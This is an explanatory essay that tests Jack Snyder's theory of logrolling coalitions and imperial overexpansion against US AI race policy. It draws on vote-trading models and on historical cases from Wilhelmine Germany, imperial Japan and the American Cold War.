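# Do technology firms and security agencies form a logrolling coalition behind an AI race?

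## What is a logrolling coalition, and why ask about one in AI policy?

A logrolling coalition is a set of groups with different aims that back each other's projects in return for support for their own. The idea entered the study of war largely through *Myths of Empire* (1991), by the American political scientist Jack Snyder, which examines great powers that kept expanding after expansion had begun to make them less safe. Its cases are Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States in the industrial age. Japan is perhaps the starkest case. Its leaders, stuck in a war in China and facing an American oil embargo, tried to escape encirclement by seizing the Indonesian oil fields and attacking Pearl Harbor, and the empire collapsed. Other governments stopped in time. Britain responded to its overstretch around 1900 by repairing relations with France and Russia so that it could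 face Germany, as Snyder recalls in *Imperial Temptations* (2003).

Snyder looks for the cause of overexpansion inside the country. Some groups want colonies, others a bigger army or navy, and others an economy that needs no foreign suppliers. They combine their programs and justify the package to everyone else as necessary for national survival. Snyder calls this justification the myth of security through expansion, the false or exaggerated claim that a country can be safe only by expanding. Many of those who spread the claim come to believe it, and so does much of the public, which makes retreat difficult even when the policy is plainly failing. Snyder holds that this myth was a major force in every case of overexpansion by an industrial great power.

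### The basic terms in a small example

Suppose a town council has nine members. Three want a deeper harbor, three want a new road and three want more police. No project has the five votes it needs. If each bloc agrees to vote for the other two projects, all three pass, although six of the nine members think each project is a waste of money. This trading of votes is called logrolling, and the three blocs form a logrolling coalition, whose members share no goal beyond keeping the bargain.

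The bargain means higher taxes, so the members tell residents that a port down the coast is about to take the town's trade. The other port may well be a competitor, but if the members describe its plans as bigger or more certain than the evidence supports, that is threat inflation. Suppose the building continues until the debt outweighs the extra trade, and the neighboring towns, alarmed, pool their money for a rival harbor. The town has then overexpanded, meaning it has expanded past the point where the costs exceed the benefits, partly because it drove its rivals together.

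Wikisum's *Snyder*, a set of unsigned graduate-school notes on the book, gives two reasons why a state's returns from expansion fall. Other countries ally against the expanding state, and it runs out of places worth conquering while the cost of administering its conquests grows.

The example also separates two claims that political speeches often combine: a claim about the danger (the other port is after our trade) and a claim about the remedy (only a bigger harbor will save us). The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Snyder's myth is mainly about the remedy, and a critic who shows that a policy backfires has not shown that the enemy was harmless.

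### Three explanations of overexpansion

Snyder tests his account against two others, and he rejects each of them as insufficient, not as irrelevant.

Realism explains foreign policy by the dangers states face in a world with no authority above them. In its harsher version, offensive realism, states try to gain as much relative power as they can because they fear that others will do the same. John Mearsheimer, its best-known defender, writes in a passage that Russia Matters quotes that the international system "often forces great powers to engage in intense security competition". On this view, the expanding states may have suffered heavy losses and still chosen correctly, because standing still would have been worse. Snyder uses realism's own reasoning to object. If states form alliances against whoever threatens them most, then aggression usually brings punishment, and a prudent government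 should learn to avoid it. He adds that great powers expand too much more often than they expand too little. An anonymous Wikisum contributor asks how that claim was tested. The doubt is reasonable, because a state that fell because it expanded too little may never have become a great power for anyone to study.

The second rival explanation is misperception. Leaders reduce their experience to maxims, such as "attack pays", and keep applying them after the evidence has turned against them. Snyder finds this explanation weak because leaders could see the record of failed expansion and picked the lessons that suited them. In *Imperial Temptations*, he gives the example of a civilian planning board in imperial Japan that pointed out contradictions in the militarists' worldview. The regime thanked its experts and fired them, which suggests that it was not simply mistaken.

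Older domestic explanations also blamed special interests, or elites who used foreign adventures to quiet discontent at home. They did not explain how a narrow group gains control of a whole state, or why leaders would follow a policy that ruins them. Logrolling explains the first, because several narrow groups together can do what none could do alone. Blowback, in which people come to believe the claims made to sell a policy, explains the second. The coalition account can also explain why two states in similar danger behave differently, since their political systems may concentrate power in a few groups or spread it among many.

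### What expansion means when the prize is a technological lead

The empires Snyder studied mostly took territory, while the contest in AI is largely over who has the best systems and whose technology the rest of the world uses. Its main physical input is the advanced AI chip, a processor that performs enormous numbers of calculations at once. Developers use tens of thousands of these chips to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's supply. The biggest buyers include the frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

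Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods to listed countries. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, recounts how the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022 on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. There is some evidence that the controls hurt. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as saying that the firm's problem was chip bans, not money. But Gorman was arguing for the controls, and one executive's complaint does not show how large their effect was.

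The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), opens by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain economic and military benefits. Phenomenal World (2025) likens the plan's export policy to the empires that the English critic John Hobson attacked around 1900, in which industrial and financial leaders brokered national policy for their own ends.

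The comparison to imperial expansion has limits. In *Imperial Temptations*, Snyder defines an empire as a powerful state that uses force to extend its influence past the point where costs rise sharply. Chip licenses and loan guarantees are not force. AI also differs from a colony because it can repay the investment even if leading the race makes the country no safer. For example, a data center built to beat China may still speed up medical research. Anyone who alleges overexpansion in AI therefore has to weigh those gains against the costs.

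The reasoning that safety lies in getting and staying ahead carries over to AI, as does the possibility that the rival's response cancels the benefit. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, potentially in the Taiwan Strait. Technology controls have already begun to escalate, but the move to Taiwan is a forecast.

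### The four parts of expansionist AI policy

Expansionist AI policy seeks security through dominance in AI. It has four parts, and a government can pursue any of them without the others.

- Racing for capability. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do.
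- Denying technology to a rival. The chip controls of 2022 are the main instrument. Their purpose, as the law firm Crowell & Moring put it in *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), is to keep the most advanced chips from foreign adversaries.
- Binding other countries to one's own technology. An executive order of July 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), set up a program to sell complete packages abroad: chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Federal loans, credit guarantees and equity investments can support the sales.
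- Removing restraints for the sake of speed. Under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", the Action Plan, whose text AGORA archives as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs agencies to repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also discourages federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws.

The last of these relies a good deal on the security argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they have "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

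Denying chips to China can conflict with exporting AI technology to friendly countries. The United States can in principle do both, and the executive order requires every export package to obey the controls. But strict controls also restrict friendly countries, because chips sold to them can be passed on to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed rules on access to computing power around the world, and allies objected. President Trump withdrew the rules and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. Janet Egan of CNAS describes this as a shift from restricting American AI technology to promoting it overseas. Her colleague Vivek Chilukuri adds that talk of dominance from Washington may make other governments hesitate to depend on American systems.

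The conflict is sharpest over chip sales to China itself. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Nvidia has taken a similar line, while Anthropic has called for tighter controls. The theorist Nick Srnicek, in a book discussed in Public Seminar (2026), attributes the wavering of American trade policy to this rivalry within the technology sector. Each faction, he argues, still needs the power of the state. This pattern is consistent with a logrolling coalition, which by its nature combines differing programs, but it is equally consistent with a set of companies that are simply fighting each other.

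### What the AI case must show

All three explanations of empire have counterparts in the debate over AI. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) gives a realist explanation, in which the rivalry is driven by the trouble outsiders have telling military AI from civilian AI. Transformer's article describes a good deal of misperception as well as lobbying. It argues that American officials have projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China, whose AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI.

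The coalition account appears in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They observe that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. Citing Snyder, they compare the industry with past groups that had privileged information, an interest in competitive policies and a habit of exaggerating foreign threats. They also acknowledge that some advocates are probably sincere. The comparison is brief and covers only part of Snyder's theory, because an industry that exaggerates a threat is not by itself a coalition.

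Rendall and colleagues also raise a more basic question, whether the US government has consistently raced at all. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and they take this as a sign that it has not. The loosening may instead be a shift from denying chips to tying customers to American suppliers, which would still be a bid for dominance.

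For Snyder's theory to apply to AI, five conditions have to hold.

1. The groups have different aims. A chipmaker may want foreign customers, a frontier AI company may want fewer rules, and a security agency may want a military advantage. If all of them simply want to beat China, they share a goal, and logrolling explains nothing.
2. They make real trades. Each group has to support something it would otherwise ignore or oppose, and get support in return. Companies that lobby side by side have not traded anything, and neither has a contractor that sells the Pentagon a product at a fair price. This is the hardest condition to document, because people who trade political favors seldom write the terms down.
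3. The security claims go beyond the evidence. If China poses the danger that advocates describe, and racing reduces it, realism is explanation enough. The claim about the remedy needs its own test. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and the risks are real and still argues that maximum acceleration with maximum denial could turn out far worse than the threat.
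4. Power is concentrated. Snyder's theory works best in a cartelized system, one in which a few interest groups hold most of the power and can block one another. Where voters, legislators and other industries can outvote those groups, they can cut the package down.
5. The outcome is worse, by the members' own standards, than the policy each would have chosen separately. A frontier AI company might get a faster and more dangerous race than it wanted, or a security agency might see sensitive chips go abroad. If every member gets what it wanted and the public pays, the case is one of ordinary special-interest politics.

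## How can trading favors produce a policy that no group wants?

Several groups can bargain their way to a policy that all of them dislike, even though each can usually refuse a bargain that would leave it worse off. This happens partly because the benefits of a government project often go to a few people, while nearly everyone shares the cost. A shipyard that hopes for a naval contract has good reason to hire lobbyists, but a taxpayer who loses a few dollars on the contract has almost no reason to fight it.

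James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of the economic study of politics, discuss this imbalance in *Simple Majority Voting* (1962), a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They argue that benefits need only be noticeably more concentrated than costs for the problem to arise, and that many government budgets meet this condition. The problem gets worse when people cannot tell how much they pay for each project. Someone who thinks a neighbor's project is nearly free will readily support it in return for help with their own. The downsides of a foreign policy can be even harder to see, because some of them, such as another country's hostility, may appear years later.

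### Three blocs and three projects

Suppose three organized blocs dominate a country's politics. The navy bloc wants a fleet, the colonial bloc wants an overseas territory, and the tariff bloc wants protection from imports. Each project gives its sponsor a benefit of 5 but imposes a loss of 2 on every bloc, including the sponsor, and another 2 on the unorganized public. These losses might come from taxes, higher prices or quarrels with other countries. Each project's losses total 8, which exceeds its benefit of 5.

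| Projects that go ahead | Navy bloc | Colonial bloc | Tariff bloc | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fleet only | +3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fleet and colony | +1 | +1 | −4 | −4 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | −6 |

If all three projects go ahead, each bloc receives 5 and pays 6, so every bloc would be better off with no projects. But no bloc has a reason to stop on its own. If the navy bloc alone gives up its fleet, it loses a benefit of 5 and saves only 2, so its net benefit falls from −1 to −4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each party does best by going ahead whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back.

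The result depends on how much of the cost the blocs bear. If each project cost every bloc and the public 1.5 instead of 2, each bloc would gain 0.5 overall and the public would lose 4.5, as in ordinary special-interest politics. The blocs harm themselves only when a project costs each of them more than about 1.67, a third of the sponsor's benefit.

### The same projects under majority voting

So far each bloc has gone ahead with its own project, but most projects need other people's consent, which a bloc can get by trading favors. Suppose each project needs the votes of two of the three blocs, and the public has no vote. Without a trade, each project fails two to one. The navy and colonial blocs can agree to vote for each other's projects, which gives each of them +1 and leaves the tariff bloc at −4. Every other pair of blocs has the same incentive. If the pairs bargain separately, each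 expecting its own deal to be the only one, all three projects pass and every bloc ends at −1.

Tullock worked through a larger case in *Problems of Majority Voting* (1959), parts of which reappear in the 1962 chapter. A township of a hundred farmers pays for its local roads out of a general tax. Only four or five farmers depend on each road, so if everyone votes selfishly on one road at a time, no road gets repaired. Each farmer therefore trades votes with enough others to win a majority for his own road. He counts the cost of the roads he promises to support in return, but not the cost of roads repaired through other farmers' bargains, which his taxes also pay for. Every road ends up in better repair, and at greater expense, than makes sense even for the farmers who live along it. A farmer who refuses to trade does worse still, because he pays for everyone else's road while his own goes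 unrepaired.

Buchanan and Tullock think that even sensible farmers who saw this coming would not hold back. Restraint works only if every farmer holds back and trusts all the others to do the same, and whoever trades first gains in the meantime.

William Riker and Steven Brams named the problem in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973). Each trade helps those who make it but can hurt others, so everyone can end up worse off when everyone trades. Casella and Macé's survey *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2020) sets out Riker and Brams's example, in which three legislators vote on six motions. Without trading, all six pass and each legislator gains 2. Two legislators then swap votes. Each helps defeat a motion the other strongly dislikes and gives up one he mildly favors. Their totals rise to 4, and the third legislator's falls to −4. After the other two pairs make similar swaps, all six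 motions fail and everyone has 0. The harm here comes from defeating motions that together would have benefited everyone, rather than from passing harmful ones as in the three-bloc example.

Such a trade works only if each side gives up a vote that changes a result. This is a problem in the three-bloc example if the blocs bargain in turn, because once the navy and colonial blocs have a deal, both their projects have a majority and the tariff bloc has no decisive vote left to offer. Dividing the projects solves the problem. Câmara and Eguia, whose work Casella and Macé review, imagine an agenda setter who decides what goes into each bill. The agenda setter puts half the fleet and half the colony into one bill, half the fleet and half the tariff into another, and half the colony and half the tariff into a third. Each bill gives two blocs +0.5 and the other bloc −2, so each passes by two to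 one. Together, the three bills leave every bloc at −1.

Snyder gives a comparable role to the statesmen who tried to reconcile the competing programs within a ruling coalition. They had to find a package that every important group would accept, and helped spread the strategic arguments for it.

Courts rarely enforce political bargains, but one reason groups keep them is that they will deal with each other again. In a model that Casella and Macé describe, legislators support one another's projects because anyone who breaks a promise can expect to lose the next vote, although this holds only if they care enough about the future. Laboratory experiments have found similar but partial cooperation. Participants approved one another's projects, but more often early in the sequence than late, when they had less to gain from continuing to cooperate.

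### When trading votes does good

Defenders of logrolling argue mainly that a simple majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. A voter who would lose a livelihood counts the same as one with a slight preference. Trading lets a minority give up votes on matters it cares little about to win on the matter it cares about most. If the sponsor's benefit in the three-bloc example were 9 instead of 5, each project's benefit would exceed its total cost of 8. All three projects would still fail by two to one without trading, but if the blocs traded votes, each would end at +3 and their combined gain would exceed the public's loss of 6.

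American Affairs makes this case for earmarks, the spending items that members of Congress insert for their own districts. It cites a 1972 paper by Dennis Mueller, Geoffrey Philpotts and Jaroslav Vanek, which argues that vote trading nearly always brings a society close to an efficient result, one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Riker and Brams conclude that occasional trading is probably good for society but that systematic trading is dangerous. Casella and Macé review half a century of theory and find that vote trading improves welfare only under strong and restrictive assumptions, though they also say that economists have never fully settled the question.

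Logrolling can also help pass a good policy, as an example from Buchanan and Tullock illustrates. They imagine that people in the eastern United States want a national program of water projects, Southerners do not care, and Westerners want only the projects in their own areas. The program can pass only if the Westerners trade votes with one another, so the Easterners should welcome the trading. Similarly, a country that needed a stronger military might get one only by giving each bloc something it wanted. Judging whether a policy was a mistake therefore requires comparing its costs with its benefits, even when there is evidence that groups traded favors to pass it.

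### What a shared justification adds

Under majority voting, the blocs can harm themselves even when they count their losses correctly. If every bloc can veto the package, each will reject it because its own net result is −1. This matters for Snyder's theory because the groups in a cartelized system can block one another, so they should be able to stop a package that hurts them all.

Now suppose each bloc believes that it loses 1 from each project instead of 2. The package appears to give every bloc 5 and take away 3, a gain of 2, so nobody vetoes it. The true result for each bloc is still −1. The blocs can make the same mistake if they know that the fleet will lose each of them 2 through taxes and foreign trouble, but wrongly believe that it also gives each of them safety worth 1.

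The outcome requires both the trade and the false belief. Even at a believed cost of 1, the colonial and tariff blocs would see the fleet alone as a loss and veto it. The bloc left out of a two-project package would do the same, so only a package with something for every bloc can pass. The false belief can be fairly modest. Any believed cost below about 1.67 is low enough, so the blocs need to underestimate the true cost by only about a sixth.

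*The Threat of Leviathan* reaches a similar, more general conclusion that if nothing can happen without everyone's consent, a result that everyone regrets must come from a flaw in how individuals reason, since no majority has forced it on anyone. But Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, extended Riker and Brams's analysis to decisions that require unanimity and found a paradox there too. A veto may therefore protect groups less well than the three-bloc example suggests. In that example, the veto works because each bloc judges the whole package at once, but governments often decide one item at a time.

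The public is harder to persuade than the blocs. Even if they believe each project costs them only 1, people who receive none of the benefits still expect to lose 3 in total. To accept the package, they would have to believe that each project makes them safer by at least as much as it costs them. This may be one reason leaders describe foreign dangers to the public in such stark terms.

### Snyder's list of myths

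Snyder describes the arguments that great powers have used to make expansion look cheaper or more valuable than it was, and groups them under three premises in the opening chapter of *Myths of Empire*.

One premise is that gains and losses accumulate. Each conquest supposedly supplies resources for the next contest, so expansion pays for itself. Advocates describe distant territories as El Dorados, easy to seize and full of riches that a rival will take if their own country does not. The argument is most tempting for a country that falls just short of supplying itself in wartime. Imperial Japan was in that position, and each advance still left it short of self-sufficiency. The AI equivalent would be the claim that a small lead compounds until no rival can catch up, which may or may not be true.

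The domino theory applies the same premise to losses, so that a small setback far away leads to collapse at home. The country may lose resources bit by bit, forward positions that make it easier to defend, or allies who conclude that it will not keep its promises. In 1898 British leaders feared that a few French explorers might claim Fashoda, an outpost on the Upper Nile. France might then dam the river and ruin Egypt's economy, the Egyptians might revolt, and Britain might lose the Suez Canal, then India, and then its own prosperity. Snyder says that no step in this reasoning holds up under scrutiny, but it nearly led Britain and France to war.

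Another premise is that the attacker has the advantage. Empires have conquered troublesome borderlands to protect the land they already held, arguing that a threat is easier to stop far away than close to home. In *Imperial Temptations*, Snyder points out that such conquests tend to move the problem. When Britain conquered what is now Pakistan, its unstable frontier shifted to Afghanistan. Between great powers, the same belief leads to preventive war, an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. For this reason, German leaders in both world wars wanted to fight Russia sooner rather than later, and their attacks ensured the hostility of a country that might not have become an enemy.

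The remaining premise is that threats make other countries cooperate, which Snyder divides into two beliefs. The first is that the enemy is a paper tiger, extremely dangerous if left alone but likely to give way when confronted. The second is that countries on the sidelines will jump on the bandwagon, joining the stronger side instead of uniting against it. The Japanese officer Ishiwara Kanji, who helped start the occupation of Manchuria, held a version of the paper-tiger belief in the 1920s. He thought that American greed made all-out war with the United States inevitable, but also that the Americans would stand by while Japan seized the resources it needed to fight them.

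Contradictory claims about an enemy are politically useful to a policy's supporters, who need the enemy to seem frightening enough to justify the expense and weak enough for the policy to work.

In 2003 Snyder expanded the list to eight themes. Most of them subdivide the three premises, but two go beyond them: the moral mission, such as France's claim to be civilizing its colonies, and the claim that the policy involves no tradeoffs. On this second claim, the enemy is weak, states are about to fall like dominoes, threats will win friends and conquest will benefit the conquered, all at once. Snyder remarks that it would be surprising if every consideration really supported the same policy. A logrolling coalition would tend to produce this kind of argument, because each group needs a reason for its own project and has to avoid attacking the others' projects.

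Most of these claims are sometimes true. Surprise attacks can succeed, and weak countries sometimes side with strong ones. The unsigned notes at Wikisum question whether the bandwagon belief is a myth at all. Snyder objects that statesmen treat the claims as general rules, exaggerating the benefits of expansion and underrating those of defense or retreat. Whether a claim is a myth depends on the case.

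### Blowback

People who invent an argument to sell a policy may know how weak it is, but their listeners often do not, and some of those listeners later run the country. Snyder calls this blowback, a term he takes from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. He describes the ministers of Kaiser Wilhelm II as conscious manipulators whose audiences, including the generation that formed the Nazi movement, fully believed German nationalist ideas. In several of Snyder's cases, the groups that had gained from such myths were themselves attached to expansion, and this helped drive them from power.

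The three-bloc example shows why it is harder to retreat when leaders believe the projects cost less than they do. Suppose all three projects have passed by majority vote, and the leaders of each bloc are cynical, privately knowing that each project costs their bloc 2. They would welcome an agreement to drop all three at once, because each bloc would rise from −1 to 0, and they might accept it if they trusted the others to keep it. Suppose their successors sincerely believe that each project costs 1. They would value the package at +2 and refuse the agreement even if they trusted the other blocs.

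Public claims can also create the danger they describe. Snyder suggests that defeat in Vietnam may have damaged America's credibility only because Americans had insisted so often that it would. A leader who calls a distant outpost vital makes losing it more damaging, even if the outpost had little value before.

Sincere belief alone is weak evidence of blowback, since people also believe in a threat when the threat is real. To demonstrate blowback, a historian has to show that the early advocates used the argument to sell the policy before they came to believe it, ideally with private documents in which they admitted doubts.

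### The rival's response

The example has so far treated the cost of a project as fixed, but that cost depends partly on what other countries do. *Quote of the day* (2013), a blog post, quotes Snyder's account of how this happened to imperial Germany. Grain tariffs antagonized Russia, the fleet antagonized Britain, and the army's plan for an offensive war turned most of the rest of Europe against Germany, leaving it surrounded by enemies.

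Suppose foreign powers form an alliance only if all three projects go ahead, and each bloc loses another 2 as a result. Every bloc now ends at −3. A bloc that dropped its project would prevent the alliance but fall to −4, so it still carries on. A bloc would have a reason to stop alone only if it lost more than 3 from the alliance. A good deal of damage can therefore build up while every group acts in its own interest.

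The alliance also strengthens the case of people at home who had said that foreigners were plotting to encircle the country, because they can now point to an actual encirclement. In *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire"* (2012), a summary of Snyder's theory for the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Robert Kelly describes how the myths start to look real even though the country itself provoked the alliance. A war to break out of the encirclement then becomes more likely. If the blocs see the alliance as proof that foreigners were always hostile, they will not expect it to dissolve when they drop a project, and even very severe consequences may fail to stop them.

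The timing of events can help distinguish this account from a realist one, in which the enemies were real all along. If the rivals settled their quarrels and united only after the expansion began, the expansion probably helped bring them together. But rivals may also be slow to unite against a real aggressor. Snyder notes that the victims of Napoleon and Hitler had trouble forming alliances, and that effective coalitions emerged mainly because both men attacked so many countries at once.

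### Why the political system matters

To explain why some countries overexpand much more than others, Snyder distinguishes cartelized systems from democracies and from unitary systems, which a single ruler or ruling body controls.

Snyder expects the worst overexpansion in cartelized systems. A few groups have enough power to demand a share of the package, and nobody has both the authority and the motive to assess its total burden. Those groups may also control the information critics would need. Before 1914, he writes, the German army and navy hid internal documents that exposed gaps in their offensive plans, so civilians could not properly challenge officers' public claims.

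According to Kelly, Snyder links such systems to when a country industrialized. Late industrializers such as Germany and Japan grew quickly under state direction, which created huge heavy-industry firms with close ties to the government and the military. These countries were democratic enough for interest groups to bargain, but not enough for the wider population to outvote them. Kelly adds that no single group wanted a major war, but their combined demands produced a more belligerent ideology than any of them had intended. Kelly also complains that the theory has almost too many parts. This criticism is fair because the theory depends on a long chain of steps from late industrialization to encirclement and war, and any of them could fail.

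In a democracy, the people who lose from expansion can vote against it. The public in the three-bloc example loses 6, more than any bloc, so it would have the strongest reason to reject the package if it could see that loss. Britain and the United States industrialized earlier and more gradually, and in Snyder's account their politics spread influence among many more interests. Open debate also lets opponents attack weak arguments. Voting does not always prevent expansion, however. Snyder describes both Britain and France as democracies at the time of Fashoda.

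A unitary system can avoid the logroll for a different reason. A ruler who answers for all three blocs would see that they together gain 5 and lose 6 from each project, and would reject it even without caring about the public. Snyder's main example is the Soviet Union, whose leaders pushed the United States hard during the Cold War but retreated when the Americans proved less passive than they had hoped. The Germans and Japanese pressed on after similar disappointments.

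This part of the theory looks the least secure, because so much depends on the ruler. Snyder says that Napoleon perfected the technique of winning popularity by exaggerating foreign threats. A ruler who does that can start an overexpansion without a coalition of interest groups.

In later work that he introduces in E-International Relations' *Realist-Liberal Divide?*, Snyder argues that the transition from autocracy to full democracy can be more dangerous than mature democracy. Leaders in a half-democratic country need mass support, which gives them a reason to spread nationalist myths, and the institutions that might expose those myths are still weak. Even a state with free elections may leave an area of policy to a few firms and officials who control most of the relevant information. People disagree about how far this describes the United States on AI.

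## How well does the theory explain earlier great powers?

Germany before 1914 fits Snyder's theory best. Its landowners, industrialists and generals each got a policy that suited them. Each policy alarmed at least one foreign power, and by 1907 Britain, France and Russia had aligned against Germany.

### Germany before 1914

Germany industrialized late and quickly. Banks financed very large coal and steel firms, which formed cartels to fix prices and divide up markets. Snyder emphasizes that the capital in these firms was hard to move. A merchant whose trade declined could switch to other goods, but the owner of a steelworks or a rye estate could not, so he had a strong reason to seek help from the state.

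The Junkers, the landed nobility of eastern Prussia, wanted tariffs on imported grain to keep the price of their own grain high. Heavy industry wanted protection from foreign manufacturers and a large navy, which would need steel for decades. The army wanted to plan a quick, decisive war without civilian interference. The landowners had little use for battleships, and the industrialists had little reason to want more expensive bread for their workers. But both groups got their projects when the German parliament voted to expand the navy in 1898 and 1900 and raised the grain tariffs in 1902. Snyder adds that heavy industry subsidized mass political groups and blocked an alliance between workers and exporters, who would naturally have opposed the package.

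The fleet was also useful at home. According to a reader's comment under *Quote of the day*, the blog post that reprints Snyder's account, it brought orders to heavy industry during a slump, pleased nationalist middle-class voters and offered work in Hamburg and Kiel, where the government hoped to draw workers away from the Social Democrats. The comment adds that the fleet kept military spending up without enlarging the army, which might then have had to accept Jews and socialists as officers. A project that benefits so many groups is hard to cancel. When critics warned that Britain could easily counter such a fleet, the government presented the program so that it could deny Britain was the target. A blog comment is thin evidence for these details, but historians have long described the fleet in similar terms.

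The three policies reinforced one another abroad. Russia paid for its industrialization with grain exports, so the German tariffs hurt it badly. Britain depended on the sea for food and trade and could not ignore a battle fleet across the North Sea. The army's war plan linked these quarrels. To avoid a long war on two fronts, the generals intended to defeat France first, by marching through neutral Belgium, and then turn on Russia. Any war with Russia would therefore begin with an attack on France, and the march through Belgium would give Britain a reason to join in. The war spread this way in August 1914.

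The order of events supports Snyder's account of Britain. In 1898, the year of Germany's first navy law, Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, while the German fleet was growing. His account fits France less well. France had resented Germany since losing Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, and it became Russia's ally in 1894, four years before the first navy law. Germany's earlier grain tariffs may have helped push Russia toward France, but Germany would probably have faced a hostile France whatever its interest groups had done.

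Mearsheimer disputes the German case more directly. In passages the blogger quotes in the comments on the same post, he calls the decision for war in 1914 "a calculated risk" that nearly succeeded, and denies that strange strategic ideas pushed Germany into a war it was sure to lose. He may be right about 1914, when Germany was already surrounded and a gamble might have looked better than waiting for Russia to grow stronger. But Snyder's theory mainly concerns the preceding twenty years, when Germany's own policies helped cause it to be surrounded, and a reasonable gamble in 1914 would not justify those policies.

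Historians have also become less interested in economic explanations of the war. The economic historian Adam Tooze describes how attacks on Fritz Fischer, the German historian who put most of the blame on Germany, helped discredit theories of imperialism. By the 1990s, historians had shifted their emphasis to political and military culture. Snyder's theory can accommodate much of this work, because a military culture that prizes attack is close to what he means by a myth. But if the officers would have prized attack without any bargain between landowners and industrialists, the bargain explains less than he supposes.

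### Japan, Victorian Britain and the Soviet Union

Like Germany, Japan industrialized late and had a powerful army and navy that civilians could not control. The army prepared for war against the Soviet Union on the Asian mainland, while the navy looked south toward the oil of the Dutch East Indies and treated the United States as its main enemy. Logrolling would explain why the government adopted both aims as national policy in 1936, even though Japan could barely afford one of them. The theory fits other events less well, because officers sometimes acted without approval, as when they seized Manchuria in 1931, and young extremists murdered politicians who stood in their way. Japan was also short of raw materials, so even a united government might have wanted an empire. Ethan Kapstein (1995), in *Is realism dead?*, a review essay that covers Snyder's book, directs readers to research on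 how economic dependence affected Japanese strategy.

Victorian Britain shows a milder form of overexpansion. It fought costly wars on distant frontiers but usually withdrew when the costs became clear. Snyder attributes the difference to early industrialization and a political system in which many interests had a voice. His chapter title, "Social Imperialism in Victorian Britain", refers to winning support at home through success abroad. In that practice a leader courts the public, whereas in logrolling a few groups trade favors. Britain was also only partly democratic for most of the period, since many working men could not vote until 1884 and women could not vote in national elections at all. Its navy and island position may have allowed it to survive mistakes that would have ruined Germany.

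The Soviet Union industrialized even later than Germany and Japan, under a dictatorship strong enough to overrule the army and heavy industry. Kelly reads Snyder as arguing that a country so far behind needed a tyrant to force through development, who could then control the interest groups. The comparison shows that a country can industrialize late and still retreat when a confrontation goes badly. The argument is less convincing for the decades after Stalin, when a committee of senior officials shared power and had more opportunity to bargain. The Soviet Union is also an awkward example of restraint, because it kept up an enormous military until its economy failed, and it collapsed in the year Snyder's book appeared.

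### The American bargain of 1950

The American Cold War case is the closest to AI policy, because it involves a rich democracy, a technological rivalry and a large defense industry. Snyder's chapter "America's Cold War Consensus" traces the consensus to a bargain over where to resist communism. The Europe-first group, which included President Truman's senior officials and many eastern bankers and exporters, wanted money and troops for Western Europe and as few commitments in Asia as possible. The Asia-first group, mostly Republicans, wanted to support Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists in China and distrusted expensive programs for Europe. In Snyder's account, the two agendas merged into global containment, a commitment to resist communism nearly everywhere.

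Congressional votes on foreign aid offer evidence of this trade. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1948 combined the Marshall Plan for Europe with aid to Nationalist China. In January 1950 the House narrowly rejected a bill to aid South Korea, then approved a revised version the next month after the administration agreed to extend aid to Chiang's Nationalists, who had by then fled to Taiwan. Both groups feared communism, so they had more in common than Germany's landowners and industrialists did. They disagreed about whether to spend limited resources in Europe or Asia, and resolved this by spending in both.

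Snyder's main example of the resulting overexpansion is Vietnam. *America, Kissinger, and the Overexpansion Trap*, in The American Conservative, quotes his judgment that the war was "a clear case of strategic overextension" and hard to explain on realist grounds, even using only what officials knew at the time. American leaders said that their allies would lose faith in them if they withdrew, but the allies denied it. However, the escalation of 1965 came 15 years after the bargain of 1950, and the leaders of 1965 could have chosen differently.

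NSC-68, a secret paper for the National Security Council, set out the program that funded containment. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, oversaw its drafting after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he hoped that Truman would publish the paper to build support for higher defense spending. Truman received it in April 1950 but did not approve it at first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the paper seemed likely to be forgotten until events abroad revived it. After North Korea invaded the South in June, Truman approved the program and tripled the defense budget.

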